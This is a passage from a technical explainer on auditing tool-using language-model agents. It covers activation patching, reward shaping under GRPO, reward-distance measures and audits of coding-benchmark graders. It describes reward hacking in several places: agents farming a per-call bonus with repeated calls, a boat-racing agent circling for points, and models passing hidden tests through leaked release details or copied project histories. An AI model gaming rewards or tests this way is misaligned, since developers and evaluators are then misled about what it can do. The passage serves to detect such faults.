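They also found that the classifier was about equally accurate at many of the middle layers, while the effect of steering fell sharply across them. A team that chose where to steer based on classifier accuracy could therefore pick a layer where steering has little effect.

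### Combining text edits with activation tests

An auditor with access to the model can combine text edits and activation tests, which give different information. Suppose the shop's system prompt contains the sentence "Look up the order before refunding it." The auditor can trace the sentence's effect as follows.

1. Run the agent on the same requests with the sentence, without it, and with a sham sentence of the same length. Record the whole response as well as the first token.
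2. Save the activation at the last token before the tool's name, at every layer.
3. Copy the activation from each run with the sentence into the matching run without it, one layer at a time, and count the calls again.
4. Do the reverse, copying from the runs without the sentence into the runs with it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with activations from the sham runs, and try random changes of the same size.

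Say the agent begins with a refund in 10% of runs with the sentence, 40% without it and 39% with the sham. The sentence's content therefore matters. After the auditor copies in the activation from layer 24, the runs without the sentence begin with a refund 16% of the time. The share of the effect that this activation reproduces is

$$m=\frac{r_{\text{patched}}-r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\text{with}}-r_{\text{without}}}=\frac{16-40}{10-40}=0.8$$

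The reverse test shows whether the sentence also works by another route, since layers after the 24th can still attend to it at its own position in the prompt. If copying in the activation from the runs without the sentence raises refunds from 10% to only 25%, about half the effect remains through that route. The two shares need not add up to one, because either route may be enough by itself in some runs.

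The auditor can narrow the test further by copying only the part of the activation that lies along a known vector. Gong and colleagues used a similar test to trace the effect of the verb. In analysis requests, they replaced the feed-forward outputs in layers 20 to 23 with those from the matching requests to act, which raised the call rate from 3% to 95%. Resetting only the part along $\mu_\Delta$ to its original value lowered the rate to 0%, while the rate was 99.5% when they reset everything else. In this case, the replaced outputs affected the call through a single direction.

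Activation measurements can also detect an influence that a count of calls would miss. If the agent looks up every order with or without the sentence, deleting it doesn't change the count. But the deletion may still bring the model closer to refunding immediately, which would appear as a smaller difference between the logits of the two tool names. The auditor could then look for harder requests on which the sentence changes the call.

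Where to measure activations depends on whether the model reasons before deciding. Gong and colleagues turned reasoning off, so the last prompt token came directly before the decision. With reasoning on, the auditor should measure at the end of the regenerated reasoning, because an activation from the end of the prompt would not reflect any changes made during reasoning.

### Models with closed weights

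All these tests require reading and overwriting numbers inside the model while it runs. This is possible with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. If the shop's agent runs on a closed model, an outside auditor can do the text edits in step 1 but not the patching.

Testing an open model instead would give only a rough indication. Wu and colleagues tried to transfer a steering vector from one model family to another and failed. The layer where Gong and colleagues intervened also varied by model, from 24 of 36 in Qwen3-8B to 31 of 32 in Qwen3.5-4B. An auditor has to refit the vectors for each model, and probably after each update to its weights.

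Compute is a smaller obstacle for open models. Tool vectors can be computed from only a few example requests, without training. Gong and colleagues used about 800 GPU-hours on high-end Nvidia chips to train their transcoders, which they have released. The rest of their experiments can run on a single workstation GPU with 96 GB of memory.

Model size is a more serious limit on what these studies can tell an auditor of a leading commercial model. The main experiments all used models with at most 27 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues report that probes for need and action also diverge in much larger models, but this doesn't show whether the same interventions would control those models. A company with a closed model could run the patching tests itself and give the results to an auditor. The auditor would also need the prompts, the random controls and the counts of broken decisions, because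 a single success rate could hide the kind of damage that Li and Li found.

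## Reward shaping and the plans it teaches

Some of the preferences that activation tests find in a finished model come from the rewards its developers used in post-training. The simplest option is to train on the task reward alone. This reward is easy to specify, but a model that rarely succeeds learns very little from it.

If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a task, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of including at least one success. The other 92% of groups contain only failures, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use image tools, points out that some questions in these failed groups become solvable with a tool. A developer who discards these questions as unsolvable may lose the cases that could teach the model when to use a tool.

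Designers add shaping rewards to get a signal from attempts that fail. These are common terms in agent training:

| Term | What earns it | How an agent can earn it without doing the job well |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Output with the required parts in the right order | Write a well-formed wrong answer |
| Valid plan | A plan that software can split into steps | List steps that make no sense |
| Successful tool call | A call that runs and returns a result | Repeat a harmless call |
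| Number of calls | Fewer calls | Skip a call that the task needs |
| Partial progress | Meeting some of the requirements | Meet only the easy ones |

Yang and colleagues add response length, style and grammar to the list. *MATCH* (2026) describes how widely reward designs for tool use vary. Some use a single yes-or-no score, some score a call's name and arguments separately, and some penalize each call. Another approach adjusts the advantages instead of the reward.

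### Rewarding a plan for its form

Feng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEARL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems and questions that require searching Wikipedia. The agent begins each task by writing a plan, and it can write new tools and save them for later tasks. A correct final answer earns 1. The agent also earns rewards for a plan that software can parse into a complete sequence of subtasks, a new tool that follows the registration format, a tool call that runs and returns a valid output, and output in the required structure. Redundant calls and failed attempts to create a tool cost it points. (The prompt promises the model $1,000,000 for a correct solution, so an auditor who read only the prompt would get the reward wrong.)

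The plan reward depends only on the plan's form, not on whether the steps would solve the task. Suppose the refund agent plans to issue the refund, then look up the order, then check the delivery date. This plan and one that starts with the lookup both parse, so both earn the full plan reward, even though an agent following the first would pay the customer before checking whether she qualifies.

The outcome reward can distinguish the two plans only when issuing the refund before the lookup leads to a bad result. If 95% of the customers who ask for a refund qualify for one, the bad plan usually ends in a correct refund too. The shop could add a check that the lookup comes before the refund, or have a second model grade the plan. But the check would cover only the rules somebody thought of, and the agent might learn to write plans that get high grades even when they are bad.

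Once every attempt in a group has a plan that parses, they all receive the same reward for parsing, so it cancels out of the GRPO advantages. But a reward for each successful call can keep favoring attempts with more successful calls, because an agent can always make another call.

When Feng and colleagues removed the step rewards together, performance dropped noticeably, but this doesn't show what the plan reward contributed. They also acknowledge that the reward may still encourage superficial *reward hacking*, raising the score without doing what the designers wanted.

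### What a bonus per call can teach

Suppose the shop trains its agent with a task reward of 1 for a correct outcome and a bonus of 0.1 for each call that looks useful, meaning it runs without error and concerns the customer's order.

| Attempt | Task reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in 2 calls | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Failure after 12 calls | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Success after 12 calls | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

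Under this reward, a quick success scores the same as a long failure, and a slow success scores far more than either. An agent therefore scores higher by looking up the kettle order eleven times before refunding it than by looking it up once.

GRPO uses these totals to update the weights. In a group with two quick successes, one long failure and one slow success, the mean reward is 1.45. The slow success gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three attempts get −0.58 each, so the update discourages the quick successes as much as the failure.

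The obvious fixes have drawbacks. If the shop gives the bonus only once per tool, the agent can collect at most 0.3, so no failure outscores a success. But the agent still gains 0.1 by calling `escalate` on a case it could have settled alone. If the shop gives the bonus only when the attempt succeeds, the long failure scores 0, but the slow success still scores highest. The model also goes back to learning nothing from failed groups, which is the problem the bonus was added to solve.

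*Learning When to Use Tools*, a student report by Srinivasan for a Stanford course, describes an agent that learned to farm a bonus of this kind. The agent was a network of about 6,000 parameters, and the experiment involved no language model. The agent chose among four actions (think, calculate, retrieve and answer) in a synthetic environment that allowed ten steps per task, although no task needed more than two calls.

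One reward gave 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for each call to the right kind of tool, and subtracted 0.05 for each call to the wrong kind and 0.01 for each step. The table compares it with a reward for the outcome alone and two rewards that penalized every call. The net score is accuracy minus 0.1 per call.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Calls per task | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 99.7% | 1.3 | 0.87 |
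| Charge of 0.05 per call | 98.5% | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| Charge of 1 per call | 53.5% | 0 | 0.54 |
| Bonus of 0.1 per useful call | 98.0% | 8.1 | 0.17 |

The agent with the bonus used nearly all of its ten steps for tool calls. It still answered 98% of the tasks correctly, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The report's measure of unnecessary calls was also zero for this agent, apparently because the measure counts only calls to the wrong kind of tool and ignores repeated calls to the right one.

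Penalizing tool calls can also make an agent use tools too little. As the penalty rose, the agent stopped using tools first on easy tasks, then on medium ones and finally on hard ones, which it could rarely answer without a tool. A penalty of 0.1 per call gave the best net score, but this was almost inevitable because the net score itself subtracts 0.1 per call. Srinivasan also chose by hand how often the agent could succeed without a tool, so the figures don't predict how a language model would behave. The farming result relies on fewer assumptions, since any agent that learns well enough will find that repeated calls increase its reward.

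### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping reward can never make a worse policy look best. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, for example an estimate of how close the agent is to finishing. This is a *potential function*. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

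The theorem says that adding $F$ to the reward at every step leaves the set of best policies unchanged, however badly the designer chose the potentials. It holds under these conditions:

- The potential is bounded and depends only on the state, so the agent gains and later loses the same number for the same state.
- The $\gamma$ in $F$ is the discount factor of the task itself.
- Every episode ends in a state with potential 0, or else episodes continue forever and $\gamma$ is below 1.

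To prove it, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The step into state $s_1$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ to the sum, and the step out of it subtracts the same amount. The terms for every other intermediate state cancel in the same way, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term is 0 if the episode ends with potential 0, and it shrinks towards 0 as $T$ grows if the episode never ends. Either way, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$.

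The agent doesn't control its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank. The sum from a later state $s$ is $-\Phi(s)$ whatever the agent does there, so the best action in each state also stays the best.

An agent gains nothing by looping, for the same reason. With $\gamma=1$, an agent that leaves a state and returns collects $\Phi(s)-\Phi(s)=0$. With a smaller $\gamma$, a loop can bring a temporary gain or loss, but the rest of the episode cancels it.

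Suppose the shop replaces its bonus with a potential of 0.1 for states where the agent has the order record and 0 for all others, including the end of the episode. With $\gamma=1$, the first lookup adds 0.1 to the score, further lookups add nothing, and the final step subtracts 0.1. In the earlier example, the quick and slow successes now each score 1, and the long failure scores 0.

The condition on the end of the episode needs care for an LLM agent because the agent's history grows with every call, so strictly speaking it never returns to the same state. If a potential counted the calls in the history, each new lookup could earn 0.1, and the total would be deducted at the final step. If the harness cuts an attempt off after 12 calls and the training code skips that deduction, the agent keeps a reward of 1.2 for a failed attempt, as it did with the simple bonus.

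### Why this kind of shaping cancels in GRPO

The theorem has an awkward consequence for the algorithm that many agent developers use. GRPO compares attempts that all start from the same prompt, so they share the same $\Phi(s_0)$. With $\gamma$ at its usual value of 1 and a final potential of 0, the shaped reward of attempt $i$ is

$$R_i'=R_i-\Phi(s_0)$$

Subtracting one constant from every reward in a group lowers the mean by that constant and leaves the standard deviation alone. The advantage is therefore

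$$\hat A_i'=\frac{\big(R_i-\Phi(s_0)\big)-\big(\mathrm{mean}(R)-\Phi(s_0)\big)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}=\hat A_i$$

Potential-based shaping has no effect on this form of GRPO. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are still equal and the model learns nothing. So if a shaping reward changes what a GRPO-trained agent learns, either the algorithm gives credit to individual steps or the reward contains terms that can change the best policy.

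Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, does give credit to individual steps. It trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict future reward, and typically scores an action largely by the rewards that soon follow it and the critic's prediction for the rest. Early in training, if the critic predicts roughly 0 everywhere, the 0.1 reward for the first lookup raises that lookup's score, even in an attempt that later fails. This effect fades as the critic learns to predict the deduction at the end. A good potential can therefore speed up early learning without changing the goal.

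SEARL adds step-level credit to GRPO by grouping steps that use the same tool, comparing the rewards collected from each step onwards, and adding the result to the advantage for the whole attempt. Potential-based shaping would not generally cancel in this comparison, because the steps in a group start from different states. But SEARL's bonuses do not have the potential-based form, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

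### Partial credit for a tool call

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained small models with GRPO on 4,000 examples of tool use. They split longer conversations into single decisions, each with a known correct answer. The reward has a format term, which is 1 if the output contains the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise, and a correctness term:

$$R_{\text{correct}}=6\cdot\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}}-3$$

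The model earns points for matching the correct tool names, parameter names and parameter values. If the correct call is `lookup_order` with `order_id` set to 4471, three points are available. An exact match scores 3 for correctness and 1 for format, or 4 in total. A call with the digits swapped, 4417, earns two of the three points and scores 2 in total. A well-formed call that matches nothing scores −2.

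Under the printed formula, calling `issue_refund` with `order_id` 4471 would also score 2, because the parameter's name and value both match. A mistaken payment would receive the same reward as a mistyped lookup. The training code may compare only calls to the same tool, but an auditor would need to check this.

An agent earns points only for calls that match the correct ones, so it cannot increase this reward by making extra or repeated calls. However, the designers need a correct call for every decision, and the agent loses points for departing from the reference answer even if its own choice would have worked.

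The table gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard. "Imitation" means fine-tuning on the same 4,000 examples without reinforcement learning. For the last column, Qian and colleagues added a bonus of up to 1 for longer reasoning.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation | ToolRL | ToolRL with length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4% | 40.7% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% | 42.0% | 53.0% | 48.9% |
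| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 36.5% | 58.4% | not reported |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 44.2% | 44.1% | 45.0% |

The gains over the untrained models reflect the whole training process, so they are weak evidence for this reward. The length bonus is a cleaner test because it changes only one term. The bonus made the Qwen models reason for longer, as intended, but the smallest model lost 13 points of accuracy. That model's success rate at recognising when no available tool fits the request fell from 56.4% to 4.5%. Nothing in the bonus concerns unsuitable tools, so an auditor who read the reward would have had little reason to expect this drop. The smallest model did even worse with a version that raised the target length during training, scoring 28.5% overall.

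High training reward was also a poor guide to quality. Models that began with a short round of imitation earned more reward during training than models that began without it, but usually did worse on the benchmarks. On the Berkeley leaderboard, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.3% with the imitation round and 58.4% without it.

### Partial credit for a travel plan

*Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that shaping can make a small model trainable. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and then writes an itinerary. The itinerary passes only if it satisfies all of the user's explicit constraints, such as travel dates, and all of the commonsense constraints that the prompt leaves out, such as avoiding overlapping journeys.

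The reward is 0 if the itinerary breaks the required data format. Otherwise it is a weighted sum of five scores:

$$r=\lambda_1 c+\lambda_2 h+\lambda_3 C+\lambda_4 H+\lambda_5 P$$

Here $c$ and $h$ are the shares of commonsense and explicit constraints that the itinerary satisfies. $C$ is 1 if it satisfies every commonsense constraint, $H$ is 1 if it satisfies every explicit constraint, and $P$ is 1 if the itinerary passes. The dense reward uses all five scores with weight 1, the category reward drops $c$ and $h$, and the sparse reward keeps only $P$. A staged version moves from dense to sparse during training. The table gives pass rates on the test set after 500 training steps, averaged over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

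| Reward | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 39.9% ± 4.3 | 42.3% ± 8.0 |
| Category | 13.3% ± 23.2 | 44.1% ± 9.4 |
| Sparse | 0% | 44.3% ± 14.1 |
| Staged | 27.1% ± 12.6 | 47.0% ± 6.9 |

For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 21.2% without training on the benchmark. Before training, the 8B model passed 0% and the 32B model 0.6%. That difference may explain why only the larger model could learn from the sparse reward. At a pass rate of 0.6%, about one in twenty groups of eight attempts contains a success, which is enough to start learning. The 8B model would almost never produce a success. With the dense reward, a single well-formed itinerary grouped with seven broken ones receives a large advantage.

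Each itinerary gets only one score, at the end. By the argument above, these terms could not have helped if they had been potential-based with a final potential of 0. They help because partly correct itineraries keep their partial credit.

Zhu and colleagues state that all the weightings preserve the same best policy. This is true if the agent can always produce a passing itinerary, because passing maximises all five scores at once, and every query in the benchmark has at least one solution. But the weightings can rank imperfect policies differently. Suppose one agent passes 40% of the time and otherwise writes broken itineraries, while another always satisfies every commonsense constraint and 90% of the explicit ones but never passes. The dense reward gives the first agent 2.0 on average and the second 2.9, but the first scores higher under the sparse reward.

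Something like this may have happened with the category reward, under which three of the five 8B runs collapsed. The published averages and their spread suggest that these runs still wrote well-formed itineraries and often satisfied all the explicit constraints, but almost never all the commonsense ones. If so, the agents settled for one of the three available points.

Training also changed how the agents planned. Early on, they called tools in a poor order and often repeated the same call, such as one to the calculator. Later they wrote well-formed itineraries but often skipped the searches needed to satisfy the constraints. More training often corrected this too. A team that stopped training once the itineraries looked right could therefore have deployed an agent that did not check its facts.

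With longer training, the two models reached nearly the same peak, 56.4% for the 8B model and 56.9% for the 32B. The 32B model needed about 3.5 times as much computation to reach a comparable level. The 8B model also improved on the retail tasks of *τ-bench*, from 9.5% to 15.1%, but got slightly worse at two other planning tests.

### A language model as the potential function

A potential function needs a number for every state, and writing one by hand is difficult when states are long texts. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose having a language model divide the task into subgoals and score from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. A separate network, trained with PPO, chooses the actions. The potential is the score multiplied by a constant, so by the theorem even badly wrong scores should leave the best policy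 unchanged. Methods such as Text2Reward and Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward code directly, don't have this guarantee.

The formula in the paper falls short of that guarantee when the subgoal changes. It is

$$F=\gamma\Phi(s',g)-\Phi(s,g)$$

with the same subgoal $g$ in both terms. Take $\gamma=1$ and a multiplier of 1, and suppose the agent completes "find the order", so that its score rises from 0 to 1 and it earns 1. The subgoal then changes to "check the delivery date", which has a score of 0. The next step subtracts this 0 instead of the 1 the agent has just collected, so the sum no longer telescopes and the agent keeps a bonus for each completed subgoal. The language model also revises the plan at intervals, so an agent could profit from plans with many easy subgoals. Using the new subgoal $g'$ in the first term, as in $\gamma\Phi(s',g')-\Phi(s,g)$, would repair this.

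The potential at the end of an episode also needs checking, because it can change which policy is best. Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result on a decision process with three states, and the best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried. They report that a potential of 1 everywhere lowered the best policy's value from 0.90 to 0.71. A final potential of 0 would have lowered it to −0.10, so the check must have left the final potential at 1. That did not change the best policy, but in the same process a final potential of −20, with 0 elsewhere, would make it better never to finish. The language model's scores cannot be negative, but they can be too high. If the model mistook a failed ending for a completed subgoal, the agent would keep a bonus for failing.

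Even with both repairs, the guarantee covers only which policy is best. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. They turned shaping off in their training runs because scoring every step with a language model would have taken weeks on their hardware, so they have not yet tested whether a good potential helps. In those runs, the agent with a language-model planner succeeded 9.3% of the time and plain PPO 28.1%, but each had only three short runs and the intervals overlapped. The planner's subgoals never matched the phrases in the completion check, so the agent spent every episode on its first subgoal.

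The method would also have no effect for a team that uses ordinary GRPO, because a correctly built potential cancels out there. Such a team has to add step-level credit or accept shaping terms that can change which policy is best.

### When the signal is worth the risk

Yang and colleagues argue that shaping and reward hacking are inseparable, because each added term gives the policy something new to exploit. In their example, the reward in a boat-racing game included points for collecting items, so the agent circled a small area to collect the same items repeatedly and never finished the race. A sparse reward is harder to exploit because it has fewer parts, but it can still reward a right answer reached for a wrong reason, such as a correct refund issued without a lookup.

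Designers can reduce the risk without giving up on shaping. One method that Yang and colleagues describe values an action by the minimum of the later step scores instead of their sum. With a sum, every extra harmless call adds a bonus, but adding steps cannot raise a minimum. Before reinforcement learning, *ToolVision* compares the model's success on each question with and without tools. It then gives a bonus for tool use only on questions where tools helped.

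*Planner-R1* tested a staged reward, which removes the shaping terms late in training, and found no clear benefit. The 32B model did slightly better with it than with the other rewards, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The 8B model did worse than when the dense reward was kept throughout training.

A team can check whether it needs shaping by sampling groups of attempts before training and counting how many contain both successes and failures. If the shop's agent already succeeds in 20% of attempts, about 83% of groups of eight will be mixed, and the outcome reward alone will give it enough to learn from. If it succeeds in only 0.1%, fewer than one group in a hundred will be mixed, and the shop will need partial credit, a larger model or easier cases to start with. The team then needs to inspect any partial credit before training, for example by scoring hand-written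 transcripts designed to exploit it.

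## Checking a reward design and the objective it produced

An auditor of a trained agent can examine both the reward its designers wrote and the objective the model pursues. A flaw in the reward doesn't always affect the model, because the agent may never discover it during training. A sound reward can also produce a goal that nobody intended, because training covers only some of the situations the agent will meet. The auditor needs the reward's code and some logged episodes to check the reward, and the model itself to check the objective.

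### Ranking logged episodes

Suppose the shop's training reward again gives a task reward of 1 for a correct outcome and adds 0.1 for each call that looks useful. The auditor can check this design as follows.

1. Compute each reward term separately for every logged episode.
2. Pair up episodes that began with the same customer request.
3. Collect the pairs that the full reward and the task reward rank in opposite orders. Each such pair is a ranking reversal.
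4. Recompute the full reward without each extra term in turn, to find out which term causes the reversals.
5. Train two short runs, one with the suspect term and one without, and compare how the agents behave.

Take four attempts at the same request from a customer who qualifies for a refund:

| Attempt | Task reward | Call bonus | Full reward | Staff's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct refund, 2 calls | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1st |
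| B: correct refund, 12 calls | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2nd |
| C: wrong refusal, 2 calls | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3rd |
| D: wrong refusal, 14 calls | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4th |

A scores higher than D on the task reward but lower on the full reward, so the pair is a reversal. Under GRPO, A gets an advantage of −0.07 in this group and D gets +0.21, so the update slightly discourages the quick, correct refund and encourages the long, wrong refusal.

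The task reward gives A and B the same score, so checking against it doesn't flag the preference for twelve calls over two as a reversal. Checking against the staff's ranking does reveal this problem.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a single number for this kind of agreement, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

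$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ and $Y_0$ count the pairs tied in only one ranking. A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. In the example, the value is 0.41 between the full reward and the task reward, but 0 between the full reward and the staff's ranking.

Pairing episodes by request matters because potential-based shaping changes an episode's total reward by an amount that depends on its starting state. Muslimani and colleagues prove that such shaping preserves every ranking only if the compared behaviours share the same distribution of starting states. If those distributions differ, harmless shaping could reverse a ranking.

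A reward can also rank single episodes in what seems the right order and still imply a bad trade-off. In a driving example from the same paper, a reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so it scores higher than a parked one. The shop's auditor should therefore ask staff how many mistaken refunds they would accept in exchange for faster service, and check whether the reward implies a similar rate.

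There is some evidence, from a small study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, that the coefficient helps designers. Access to it raised by 41% the rate at which they picked rewards that trained good agents, though the task was a toy problem about a hungry and thirsty agent.

The retraining step tests whether the suspect term affects what the agent learns. However, removing a term also changes how strongly GRPO weights the others. A third run can control for this by shuffling the bonus among the attempts in each group, so the agent receives the same bonuses but they no longer depend on what it did. If only the run with the real bonus produces repeated lookups, the bonus is the likely cause. If no run produces them, the runs may have been too short for the agent to find the loophole.

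### What EPIC and STARC compare

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to compare two rewards directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because rewards with very different numbers can favour the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward leaves the preferred behaviour unchanged, and so does adding potential-based shaping when its conditions hold.

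Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are randomly drawn states and $A$ is a random action. If a designer has added the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, the first part inside the brackets contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the second contributes $+\Phi(s)$, which together cancel the shaping term. The remaining averages over random states cancel one another.

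EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive multiplier. It is 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards.

A small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. Let $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ be the best policies under rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and let $G_A$ be the expected return under $R_A$. Then

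$$G_A(\pi_A^*)-G_A(\pi_B^*)\le\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

The constant $K$ is large if the chosen transitions rarely include ones that the best policies make. With uniform sampling, it can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which makes the bound useless for an agent whose states are whole conversations. The right-hand side is also infinite at $\gamma=1$, the usual setting for language models, so the shop would need a version for episodes of limited length.

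Another problem is that EPIC pairs states at random, so one state might come from a conversation about a kettle and the next from a conversation about a lamp. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate for transitions unlike those in its training data.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of reward distances with stronger guarantees for a known environment. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances ignore differences that come from shaping or scale, or that average out. For example, if the bank confirms refunds at once half the time, a reward of 1 for every refund is equivalent to a reward of 2 for a refund confirmed at once and 0 for any other. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

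Suppose $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. With $J_1$ for the expected return under $R_1$, the loss from switching to $\pi_2$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. This covers every pair of policies, which is useful because real training rarely reaches the best one. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such switch would be costly. EPIC provides neither guarantee in this form. Its bound depends on the size of the numbers in the reward, which shaping can inflate, rather than on the gap between the best and worst policies.

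In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with the actual loss at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates from samples are less reliable. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for a reward and its negative was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

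For the shop, these distances are most useful for comparing reward drafts in a small simulator. Ranking reversals are easier to obtain for the real agent, and they come with examples staff can read. Neither method can find a fault in the task reward if the auditor uses that reward as the standard.

### Auditing the grader

A task reward comes from a *grader*, which may be a set of software tests, a database comparison or another model. People or programs supply the grader from outside, so it needs an audit like any other supplied part. OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks show that even carefully chosen graders can often be wrong. These benchmarks measure finished models, but developers use similar tests as training rewards.

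OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, concerns a benchmark of 500 software problems. In each one, a model has to fix a reported fault without seeing the tests that will grade the fix. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

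- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The sample came from problems that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the rest. The sample also over-represents tests that are too strict, because problems whose tests accept bad fixes would seldom be among those the model often failed.

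OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by selecting 500 problems from 1,699 candidates, after three engineers had reviewed each candidate. Developers who take training tasks from similar projects and review them less have little reason to expect better tests.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in February and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and a separate review by five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true number could be higher.

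This audit also found tests that accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent review put it at 4.1%. An auditor who relied on the agents alone would have missed many of these cases.

Strict and lenient tests would harm training in different ways. Suppose two of four attempts fix the fault correctly, but only one uses the name a strict test requires, `get_annotation`. GRPO then reinforces that attempt and discourages the other correct fix as strongly as the two failures. The model learns to guess names, or to remember them from the original project. A lenient test rewards incomplete work, so the model can learn to stop as soon as the tests pass.

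Models already seem to pass some tests in ways the designers did not intend. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible from their descriptions. On one, its reasoning included details of a later software release that revealed what the hidden tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

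A team can audit a grader by collecting correct solutions that differ in irrelevant details and incorrect solutions that look plausible, then measuring how often the grader gets each kind wrong. The team should read a sample of passes as well as failures.

### Inferring an objective from behaviour

Even with a sound grader, good behaviour in training doesn't establish which objective the model has learned. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who ranks three options A, B, C, and an agent that has learned to rank them A, C, B. The agent always chooses A, so nobody notices the difference until A becomes unavailable and the agent chooses C, the user's last choice.

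The refund agent could have the same fault. Its designers want it to issue a refund when one is due, to escalate the case if it can't, and never to close the complaint without an answer. If refunds always worked in training, the agent might have learned to prefer closing the complaint to escalating it, and the shop would discover this only when the payment system failed.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. For a language model, an auditor can compare the model before and after training. Assume that training maximised a reward $R$ minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from the earlier model. The prior-times-value rule for combining action priors with values then applies, with the earlier model as the prior. Solving it for the reward of a response $\tau$ to a prompt $x$ gives

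$$R(x,\tau)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(\tau\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

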